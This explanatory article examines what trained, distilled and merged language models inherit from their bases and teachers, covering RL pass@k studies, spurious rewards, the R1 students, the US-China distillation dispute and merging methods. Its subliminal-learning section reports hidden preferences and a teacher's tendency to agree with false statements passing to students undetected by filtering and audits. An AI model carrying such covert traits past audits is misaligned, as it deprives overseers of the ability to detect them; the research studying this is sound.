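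The starting model here, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already learned from a stronger teacher model. Even if reinforcement learning added little to its range, pretraining didn't necessarily supply all the rest. Yue and colleagues found that a similar distilled model stayed well above its own base at every *k* they tested, so their argument applies to reinforcement learning, not to later training in general.

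Fine-tuning on examples can also widen the range of problems a model can solve. Wu, Xuan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, one by fine-tuning on examples and one by reinforcement learning. On the Minerva benchmark, the reinforcement learning copy scored higher with one attempt per problem (40.8% to 36.0%), but the fine-tuned copy scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9% to 55.2%). Fine-tuning on examples gives the model solutions it did not write, while in reinforcement learning it learns only from its own attempts.

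Cursor reports a different result for Composer 2. During reinforcement learning, both its average score and its best-of-K score (the best of several attempts) rose on held-out tasks and CursorBench. Cursor concludes that training widened the range of problems the model could solve, as well as improving how it chose among solutions it could already produce.

This is important evidence because Composer 2 has about a trillion weights, far more than the models in the other experiments, and works on long programming tasks with tools. Yue and colleagues had suggested that interaction over many steps might let reinforcement learning find something new. How strongly the result counts against their conclusion depends on *K*, since their trained models also led when *k* was small. The comparison also starts after Cursor's continued pretraining, so it shows what reinforcement learning added to that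 model, not what all of Cursor's work added to Kimi K2.5.

### Experiments that control what the base knows

Outsiders don't know exactly what data a commercial base model was pretrained on. Some researchers have therefore pretrained small models on data they chose themselves, so they could tell which problems were new to the models.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with 100 million weights on generated word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

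On problems with 2 to 10 operations, training raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42% when the model practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally. Practice on problems that were too easy or too hard didn't have the same effect. Ordinary pretraining data covers standard mathematics tests well, which could explain why Yue and colleagues found that training didn't expand the range of test problems models could solve.

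In a second experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue varied the share of pretraining data made up of simple problems set in an unfamiliar context, such as a school instead of a zoo. When the share was zero or 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to that context. When it was 1%, reinforcement learning succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. So even a small amount of relevant pretraining data may make later training much more effective, and a developer who doesn't know what the pretraining data contained can't tell whether the model has seen such material.

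Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained chess models with between 5 million and 1 billion weights. They pretrained the models on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning, rewarding a model only if every move in its solution was correct. Pass@1 rose throughout, while in the larger models pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly.

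The chess experiments also showed how training affected single moves. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely.

A move with a 4% probability turns up at least once in 16 attempts about half the time. But if a puzzle needs three such moves in a row, the whole solution has a probability of about 1 in 16,000, and pass@256 is under 2%. Raising the probability of each move to 60% would raise that of the whole solution to about 22%. The model would then be solving a puzzle it had almost never solved before, using only moves it already made occasionally. Whether to call this a new ability is partly a matter of definition.

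In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested combination directly by controlling the fine-tuning data of existing small models. One operation moved the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and another added three to the first digit. Qu taught the models each operation separately, gave some models a few examples of the two combined, and then trained them all with the same reinforcement learning. The test problems required two to four operations in sequence.

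| Model and fine-tuning | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 before | pass@64 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B, operations taught separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B, operations taught separately | 0% | 47.6% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

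The Qwen model in the first row could do each operation almost perfectly but never combined them, so it never earned a reward and learned nothing. Gemma looked the same on the test problems, but Qu found that it had solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough for it to start learning. After 100 examples that combined the operations, Qwen's pass@64 rose considerably, which looks like a new ability. After 300, most of the improvement was in pass@1, which looks more like reliability. Qu concludes that whether training adds abilities or brings out existing ones depends on what the base model can already do.

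In *Select and Improve* (2026), Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman fine-tuned copies of a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or by either method at random. All three versions scored about 80% on short puzzles. After the same reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the copies trained on both methods scored at least 95%, while those trained only to work forwards scored about 60% and those trained only to work backwards scored about 50%. The successful models had mostly learned which method suited which puzzle, and the researchers saw no new methods appear.

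The three kinds of copy had about the same score beforehand and received the same training, yet one gained far more, so a model's gain over its base depends on more than the training method. Shen and colleagues also found that results depended on pretraining. The better a chess model predicted human moves before reinforcement learning, the higher it scored afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.93 or more, and models pretrained on more games also improved faster. They saw the same pattern in a 1-billion-weight language model trained on mathematical text.

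### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, so that wrong answers were as likely to be rewarded as right ones. The model's score on MATH-500, a common set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which come from other developers, often gained nothing from such rewards.

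Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they can't have taught the model any. The random run works like a placebo in a medical trial. Without it, the whole 29.1-point gain would seem to come from learning which answers were right, but only the 7.7-point difference between the two runs clearly depends on correct feedback. Someone who tested a new reward only on Qwen might report a large gain from a reward that did nothing useful, so Shao and colleagues recommend testing methods on several model families.

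They attribute the effect to the way GRPO limits, or clips, how far an answer's probability can move in one update. For a piece of text to which the model already gives a very high probability, the upper limit can be above 100%, so it never applies. Random upward and downward pushes then don't cancel out, and the model's existing habits get stronger. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, identifies Qwen's habit as reasoning in the style of computer code.

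Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the main cause is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in Qwen2.5's pretraining data. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly without being given the full question. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen completed none of the problems.

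They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily on these and passed the original model's best score from 16 attempts. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers ruined its performance. This supports contamination as an explanation, but long calculations also differ from MATH-500 problems in other ways. The researchers also had to use a graded reward that gave credit for near misses, instead of marking answers right or wrong.

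*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open. It cites a third explanation, that the model's strength matters most, along with evidence that clipping is too weak to account for the gains and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports a result that memorised problems can't easily explain. The researchers replaced the training problems with meaningless random text and gave rewards by coin toss. The final accuracy of an OLMo 2 model depended sharply on whether they included a general instruction to solve a maths problem. They interpret this as the instruction drawing out skills the model already had, and they saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

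Under either explanation, the gains on MATH-500 came largely from something already in the base model. If that was skill, later training deserves credit for making it usable, but if it was memorized test answers, the gains are little evidence of mathematical ability. Testing both models with the same harness doesn't remove this problem, because contamination may not raise both scores equally. The base model may have memorized an answer but fail to give it in the required form, and later training can correct the form.

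### Base models that score too low

A gain can also look too large because the base model's score is too low. Developers often test a base model with a chat template, the fixed layout that separates a user's message from the model's reply. A model that has only been pretrained may never have been trained on this layout. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the official template substantially lowered the scores of Qwen2.5's base models on MATH-500. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought it up to the score the original model got without the template.

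Suppose Alder scores 40% on a test with a chat template and 52% with a plain prompt, while Alder-Math scores 55% with the template. Alder-Math leads by 15 points when both models use the template, but by only 3 when Alder uses the plain prompt. The other 12 points reflect familiarity with the template, just as part of Composer 2's gain may reflect familiarity with Cursor's tools.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared published claims about reinforcement learning, including the one in *Spurious Rewards*, with base-model scores from two other sources. One was the Qwen2.5 developers, who put a few worked examples in the prompt. The other was *A Sober Look at Progress*, a separate evaluation that used no examples. Both used simple, standard prompts. Chandak and colleagues accept that comparing a trained model without examples to a base model with them is not entirely fair. But they argue that if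 a method improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the base model given a few examples, which are easy to add.

Formatting can inflate a gain even without a chat template. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, most of the early improvement came from the model learning to put its answers inside the required tags. The researchers also kept a lenient score to separate correct answers from correct formatting. Over 2,000 more training steps, the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, a smaller gain that formatting can't explain.

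## What does a distilled model take from its teacher?

In reinforcement learning, a model gains nothing from a problem it never solves. Distillation avoids this limit because another model, the teacher, supplies the solutions. The student can therefore gain abilities that its base model lacked, and these come partly from the teacher, even though the student doesn't contain the teacher's weights. The student can also pick up habits and preferences that nobody meant to pass on.

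### How a student learns from a teacher

Distillation began with a 2015 paper by three Google researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton. According to Quanta Magazine, developers then often ran many models together to improve performance, which was cumbersome and expensive, and the researchers wanted to transfer the combined skill to a single model. Ordinary training treated all wrong answers as equally bad, but a good model's probabilities show which ones are nearly right.

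Suppose a teacher has to continue the sentence "The capital of Australia is". It gives Canberra a probability of 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. In distillation on full probabilities, the developer compares the two lists at every position in a text and adjusts the student's weights to bring its list closer to the teacher's. A common measure of the mismatch is

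loss = Σ *p*ₜ log(*p*ₜ / *p*ₛ)

Here *p*ₜ and *p*ₛ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to a token, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The loss is zero only if the lists are identical, and in this example it is about 0.38. A training step pushes the student's score for Canberra up in proportion to the gap of 0.40, and the scores for Sydney and Melbourne down in proportion to their gaps of 0.22 and 0.18.

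In distillation on sampled text, the teacher writes one continuation and the student trains on it as if it were correct. If the teacher writes "Canberra", the student gets a push of 0.50 towards Canberra. In 8% of samples, though, the teacher writes "Sydney", and the student gets a push of 0.70 towards the wrong city. Averaged over many samples, the push towards Canberra is 0.40, the same as with full probabilities. But any single sample is a noisier guide, so the student usually needs more training. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) needed fewer training steps to pass on a teacher's preference with full probabilities than with sampled text.

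Companies that sell access to a model over the internet generally return its text but not its full probabilities. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the newsletter Interconnects, therefore treats distillation in the original sense, which trains the student on those probabilities, as impossible with such models. A developer who has the teacher's weights has more options, such as on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each token. This corrects the mistakes the student actually makes.

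Sampled text has one advantage, which is that a developer can discard the bad samples. If a teacher solves a problem on 60% of its attempts and the developer keeps only the correct ones, the student trains only on correct solutions. Whoever checked the answers then deserves some of the credit for the student's abilities.

### The R1 students

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and six smaller student models in January 2025. One of the students, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, has the same kind of origins as the invented Alder-Think. Its weights come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had pretrained for mathematics, and its training examples come from DeepSeek.

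*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes those examples. For about 600,000 of them, an intermediate version of R1 wrote several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct, readable ones. About 200,000 more, on subjects such as writing and translation, drew on the training data of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, so "distilled from R1" is a simplification. DeepSeek then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B for two or three passes through the whole collection, with no reinforcement learning. The collection contains about 4.3 billion tokens, while DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used 14.8 trillion, more than 3,000 times as many.

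Measuring the gain requires scores for the base and the student from the same evaluation harness. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) provides these for mathematics. The table combines them with DeepSeek's own scores for the student and the finished R1. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming contest problems.

| Model and tester | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
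| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base, outside test | 20.7 | 64.3 | – | – |
| Student, outside test | 52.3 | 94.1 | – | – |
| Student, DeepSeek's test | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1, DeepSeek's test | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Measured with the same harness, the gain is about 30 points on both mathematics tests. Contamination could explain part of the MATH-500 gain, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete many of those problems from memory. But the score also rose from 8.7% to 39.0% on the 2025 AIME, which took place after both models were released. The contest has only 30 problems, so each score is uncertain by several points, but the gain is much larger than that.

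Another kind of further training might not have helped as much. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's own fine-tuned version of the same base, solved 5 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, according to the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek's student averaged between 16 and 17 on the same problems.

A distilled model's ability also depends heavily on its base. DeepSeek's releases show this clearly because all six students trained on the same examples. On the 2024 AIME, the student with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9%, the one with 7 billion scored 55.5%, and the one with 32 billion scored 72.6%. DeepSeek also fine-tuned its own V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights, on these examples as a step towards R1, and that model scored 78.1%. The base's size seems to have mattered more than its developer, since a student built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.4%, about 5 points below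 the Qwen student of similar size.

The student's name starts with the teacher's, so the two are easy to confuse. If a service offered the 7-billion-weight student as "DeepSeek-R1", customers would get a model with about a hundredth of R1's weights and a GPQA score 22 points lower. A customer who tried it on easier mathematics might not notice, because the two differ by less than 5 points on MATH-500. Publishing the student's test results as R1's would also make the teacher look much weaker than it is.

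A distilled model's internal state can stay close to that of its weight parent, the model it was trained from. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property of a prompt from a model's internal state. The researchers trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to models distilled from them. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests, the probes' accuracy measure changed by at most 0.011, from starting values of about 0.9. The sample doesn't rule out somewhat larger losses, but someone with a monitor built for the base model could probably reuse it on the distilled one.

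### Ability or style

An early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), suggested that distillation mostly transfers style. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, mainly ChatGPT conversations and answers that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers, who didn't know which model had written which answer, rated roughly 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

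But on automatic tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the models did no better than their own base models, and sometimes worse, no matter how much of this data they had trained on. They had learned to produce confident, well-organised answers like ChatGPT's, but the facts were often wrong. Starting from a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data.

But imitation did work on a narrow task. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate roughly 6,000 questions and answers modelled on a single factual test. A model trained on them improved greatly on that test, nearly matching ChatGPT's accuracy.

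The R1 students are more like this second experiment than the first. They trained on nearly 30 times as many tokens as the largest imitation set contained, about half of their examples were mathematics, and the reasoning examples included worked reasoning as well as final answers. Imitating style alone can't produce the right answer to an AIME problem. Yue and colleagues also found that a distilled model outperformed its base model however many attempts each got, which is further evidence that distillation transferred ability from the teacher.

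Students also seem to copy the teacher's manner, and not always to their benefit. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with the instruction-tuned versions of their bases. On its measure of alignment with human cognition, the distilled models averaged 0.34 and the instruction-tuned models 0.53. The distilled models also used about 2.4 times as many tokens for each correct answer. They may have learned to write at length like a reasoning model without learning when a problem needs it.

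How much a student gains also depends on what it can already do. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), matching a teacher's probabilities raised scores on OlympiadBench, a mathematics test, by 4.3 points for a student with 0.6 billion weights and by 2.6 points for one with 1.7 billion. A student with 4 billion weights gained nothing, and one with 8 billion lost a point. The 4-billion-weight student had solved only 48% of the problems beforehand, so it still had plenty of room to improve. Gains on programming also shrank as students got larger, but stayed slightly positive.

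### Preferences hidden in unrelated data

A student can also acquire traits that its training text never mentions. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in a 2025 study. As Tang and colleagues describe the experiment, a teacher with a preference for a particular animal generated data, and the researchers filtered out every explicit reference to the animal. A student trained on this data still acquired the preference, even when the data was only number sequences. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student had started from different random weights.

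A much smaller experiment helps explain why shared initial weights would matter. It uses an image classifier with ten digit outputs and a few extra outputs that have no meaning (three in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, 2026). Researchers train a teacher to recognise handwritten digits, using only the digit outputs. They then take a student with the same initial weights and train it on random noise to match only the teacher's extra outputs. Madl (2026) reports in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* that the student's digit outputs then classify digits well above chance, even though it never saw a digit in training.

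The mathematics is short if the changes in the weights are small. Write Δ for the change that digit training made to the teacher's weights, and *J* for the matrix of how much each extra output changes per unit of change in each weight. The teacher's extra outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. Training the student to reduce the squared difference moves its weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ, and the overlap between this direction and the teacher's own change is

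Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student's first step takes it towards the teacher or, at worst, sideways. This guarantee would fail if the two networks started from different random weights, because their outputs would also differ for that reason. In this setting, Madl found that the cosine between the student's first step and Δ predicted how much digit-recognising ability passed to the student, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. A developer could therefore estimate the transfer before training the student.

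The need for shared weights is less strict in language models. Tang and colleagues repeated the number experiment on small models, mostly with 160 million weights, whose initial weights and pretraining data they could vary separately. They compared each student's probability of naming the target animal with that of control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (points) |
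| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect does not require shared initial weights, since even the last three rows contain far more successes than chance would produce. But shared initial weights make it much stronger, and a student whose weights and data both come from the same family seems the most exposed to it.

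Tang and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. They replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers, keeping only how often the teacher had used each number. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another. The preference had evidently changed which numbers the teacher used most, and those frequencies alone were often enough to influence the student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that training on numbers unrelated to the teacher's trait often made related traits more probable as well.

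Filtering the data is therefore weak protection. Madl removed the name of a commercial entity from the training signal, but the student's probability of producing that name still rose about 2,500-fold, to an average of 0.40, because related words carried the preference. A tester can at least look for a word that has become suspiciously probable. In another experiment, the teacher tended to agree with false statements, and Madl removed the words that mark agreement and correction. About 63% of the tendency still passed to the student, and none of the four audits Madl tried detected it.

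Madl concludes that, for this kind of behaviour, records of how a model was made are more useful than checks on the finished model. This is a strong argument for asking about data parents as well as weight parents. A tester who knew only that Alder-Think came from Alder would have no reason to look for Birch's faults in it.

More visible habits also pass between unrelated models. In *Asking Back* (2026), students from three model families picked up a single Llama teacher's conversational habits, such as ending an answer with a clarifying question. Such traces can last through further training. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found R1's patterns of sentence structure in twelve models that other groups had made from the R1 students.

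### The dispute over Chinese models

The United States and China are in a dispute over the same technique. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported that others had used their models' outputs for distillation without permission. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April, the White House official Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to extract abilities from American models.

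The most detailed accusation came in September, in a joint cybersecurity advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The three US security agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from American models, and that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

The agencies also list teachers for particular students, including GPT-4o for Moonshot's Kimi-K2. If they are right, Cursor's Composer 2 may have an OpenAI model as a remote ancestor, because Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, which descends from Kimi-K2-Base. That depends on whether Moonshot used GPT-4o's outputs in pretraining or only later, after Kimi-K2 and Kimi K2.5 diverged.

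Another of their lists, of the models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3, is hard to accept as it stands. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, but the original R1 was already public that January. DeepSeek may have used these newer models to train later versions of R1 and V3, but it couldn't have used them to train the R1 that produced the six students.

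China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. According to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, the ministry considers distillation a neutral method used by developers everywhere, including in the US. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek says that it pretrained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models and that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. It denies adding such text on purpose in the final phase of pretraining. These statements are about the base model's pretraining and don't cover everything DeepSeek did afterwards.

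DeepSeek also has experimental evidence for independent progress. It trained R1-Zero from V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples, and its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The finished R1 scored only about 2 points more. Because V3-Base may already have been trained on other models' reasoning from the web, DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. The resulting model scored 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. So a model can develop some reasoning skill without training on o1's outputs, but 22.3% is far below R1-Zero's 77.9%, and the test doesn't rule out training on text from older models such as GPT-4.

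Outside assessments of how much Chinese models depend on distillation differ widely. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls it essential to their rise, based on Chinese academic and industry papers. A Reuters review of more than 300 documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' outputs. Such documents are good evidence that Chinese organisations use and value distillation, but weaker evidence of how much worse the models would be without it.

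The blog post *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that a stronger model's outputs are a very efficient way to start off a model's reasoning but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that talent, infrastructure and resources explain much of Kimi's success. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) call the influence of distillation plausibly significant. They count it as one of several ways Chinese models benefit from American work, alongside smuggled chips and purchased training environments.

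### Separating distillation from independent progress

The size of the alleged transfer doesn't settle the question. A few billion tokens is a tiny fraction of a modern pretraining run, but training on 4.3 billion raised a 7-billion-weight model's AIME score by about 30 points. That student was far weaker than its teacher, though, and a company that already has a strong model might gain much less.

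The most direct evidence would come from training the same base model twice, once with the teacher's text and once with whatever the developer would have used instead. DeepSeek did something close to this with its own teacher, R1. Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. When fine-tuned on R1's examples instead, the same base scored 72.6%, which is 25.6 points higher. But V3-Base, which is about 20 times larger, reached 77.9% by reinforcement learning alone. A teacher therefore seems most valuable to developers whose own base is small, which fits the results of *Beyond Imitation*.

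Distillation might still save a large developer time and money, as the US agencies allege. DeepSeek estimates that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero cost about $202,000 in rented computing time. If that is right, training on a teacher's text instead of doing that run would have saved little. However, the figure excludes the pretraining of V3-Base and any failed experiments.

Outsiders can't rerun a Chinese company's training, so they would need its records to tell what its model took from a teacher. An American company's logs can show that someone collected its model's answers, but only the Chinese company's training data can show which of those answers it used and at what stage. Dated intermediate versions of the model would also help, because a skill that was present before the alleged teacher became available can't have come from that teacher.

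Performance is a less reliable guide. The White House claimed in its memo that models made by unauthorised distillation don't match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026) disputes this in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. A student that beats its teacher must have got something from elsewhere, but this could be a second teacher, careful filtering or the developer's own reinforcement learning. Similar writing habits may identify a teacher, but a company could have used the teacher's outputs only to improve the style of a model that could already solve the problems.

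If American companies effectively blocked distillation and Chinese progress slowed soon afterwards, that would suggest distillation had contributed a lot to that progress. The result would be much harder to interpret if the United States restricted chip supplies at the same time.

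## What does a merged model inherit?

Unlike a distilled model, a merged model is built directly from its parents' weights. Merging involves no further training, so all the merged model's abilities and faults come from its parents in some form. The faults include any test answers that the parents memorised. A merged model can itself be merged with others, so a model may have dozens of ancestors after a few rounds.

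### The arithmetic

The simplest merging method averages the parent models' weights one at a time. If a weight is 1.2 in one fine-tuned model and 0.9 in another, it becomes 1.05 in the merged model.

Task arithmetic, which adds scaled task vectors to the base, can give the same result. If the weight is 1.0 in the base, its entries in the two task vectors are +0.2 and −0.1, and with a factor of 0.5 for each, the merged weight is

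1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 1.05

A negative factor subtracts a task vector, which developers can use to remove an unwanted ability.

The two changes partly cancel, so the merged model keeps only a quarter of the 0.2 increase that fine-tuning gave this weight in the first parent. If that increase mattered for the first parent's task, the merged model may do worse at it. Researchers call this interference, and several newer methods try to reduce it.

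TIES first sets the smallest entries of each task vector to zero, on the theory that they are mostly noise. For each weight, it then finds the dominant sign across the parents and discards any entry with the opposite sign. In the example, +0.2 outweighs −0.1, so only the +0.2 remains. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tests a version that adds up the remaining entries and divides by the number of parents. This gives a merged weight of 1.0 + 0.2/2 = 1.1, before any further scaling.

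DARE drops a random share *p* of the entries and divides the rest by 1 − *p* to compensate. With *p* = 0.9, an entry of +0.2 has a 90% chance of becoming 0 and a 10% chance of becoming 2.0, so its average is still 0.2. At any given weight, the entries from both parents survive only 1% of the time, so they rarely conflict.

All these methods normally need parents that share a base. Suppose that in one network, the first unit of a layer detects numbers and the second detects questions, while in a separately trained network the roles are swapped. Both networks work because each one's later layers were trained to fit its own arrangement. Averaging the networks produces two units that each half-detect both numbers and questions. Models fine-tuned from one base usually avoid this problem because their units still have roughly the same roles. To merge models with different bases, a developer first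 has to match up their units.

Models that share a base do not always merge well. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites a merge of CodeLlama with Llama-2-Chat that performed much worse, although both descend from Llama 2. It lists differences in architecture and in how models split text into tokens as reasons such merges can fail.

### What merging does to ability

A merged model can inherit a substantial ability intact. ByteDance Seed's *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) cites a case in which DARE combined WizardLM, a general assistant, with WizardMath, a mathematics specialist. The merged model scored 66.3 on the GSM8K word problems, compared with WizardLM's 2.2. This ability came from WizardMath, so the result isn't evidence that merging created a new one.

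Hitit and colleagues tested something closer to the practice of hobbyists, who merge whatever models are available. They downloaded twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama and Qwen base models, which had 3 to 8 billion weights. They merged random selections of these versions using six methods and tested the merged models on sixteen benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

Only a quarter of the fine-tuned models beat their own base, and on average they scored 1.1 points below it. Part of that loss may come from testing the models without chat templates, which some of them had probably been trained with. The table shows how far merges of these models scored above or below the base, which averaged 55.3.

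| Method | 2 parents | 4 parents | 12 parents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.50 | +1.02 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −2.55 | +1.07 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −1.75 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.23 | −5.36 |

Task arithmetic, the oldest of these methods, was the only one that reliably produced a noticeable gain. Every task arithmetic merge with six or more parents beat the base. Model Stock moves only part of the way from the base to the parents' average, so its results stayed close to the base's. TSV-Merge, Iso-C and Subspace Boosting break the changes into their main directions and adjust those. TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved the weights much further from the base than the other methods did, which Hitit and colleagues think is why these two did so badly.

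The effect of TIES was small partly because of the settings. The researchers kept only the largest 10% of each task vector's entries and multiplied the combined change by 0.1. In the one-weight example, the weight would move only from 1.0 to 1.01, even if its entry survived the trimming.

Hitit and colleagues also report that task arithmetic usually beat the best single parent, but this comparison is hard to trust because, for one of the Qwen models, they list 75% of the individual fine-tuned models as beating the supposed best one, which is impossible. The comparison with the base model doesn't have this problem.

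By the increment method, twelve parents together added about 1 point to a score of 56, and the base supplied the rest. But the benchmarks may miss much of what the parents had learned. One parent appears from its name to evaluate offers on the television show *Shark Tank*, and no test of general knowledge would detect whether a merged model could still do that.

*MergeBench* tests how well merged models keep their parents' specialities. The study fine-tuned separate copies of eight Llama and Gemma models for mathematics, coding, following instructions, understanding several languages and refusing harmful requests. It then merged the five specialists from each base and divided the merged model's score in each field by the score of the specialist in that field. The best methods kept up to about 80% of the specialists' performance for pretrained bases with 2 or 3 billion weights, and over 90%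 for those with 8 or 9 billion.

These percentages include what the base could already do. If Alder scores 40, Alder-Math scores 55 and Alder-Blend scores 50, the merge has 91% of the specialist's score but only two thirds of its gain over the base. A single model trained on all the fields at once generally did better in those fields than the merges did. The merges retained more of the base's other knowledge, probably because they stayed closer to its weights.

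A model merged from two strong parents often scores somewhere between them. This was mostly the case when Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, merged Alibaba's general Qwen2.5 assistant with its mathematics model or its coding model. SLERP, which blends two models along an arc instead of a straight line, gave the best results, while TIES and a combination of DARE and TIES gave the worst. DARE also tended to rank low in *MergeBench*, so neither TIES nor DARE reliably fixes interference.

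### Merging within one training programme

Developers also merge checkpoints, copies of a model saved during a single training run. The paper *WSM* (2025) treats this as a form of averaging over time, separate from merging independently trained models.

In ByteDance's experiments, averaging checkpoints raised a 100-billion-weight model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 54.3 to 61.6. Averaging had much the same effect as the final phase of training, in which developers normally lower the learning rate gradually so that the weights settle. ByteDance split one run in two and trained both copies on another 250 billion tokens, one with a falling learning rate and the other with a constant rate. Averaged checkpoints from the constant-rate copy performed better than the falling-rate copy early on and about as well later.

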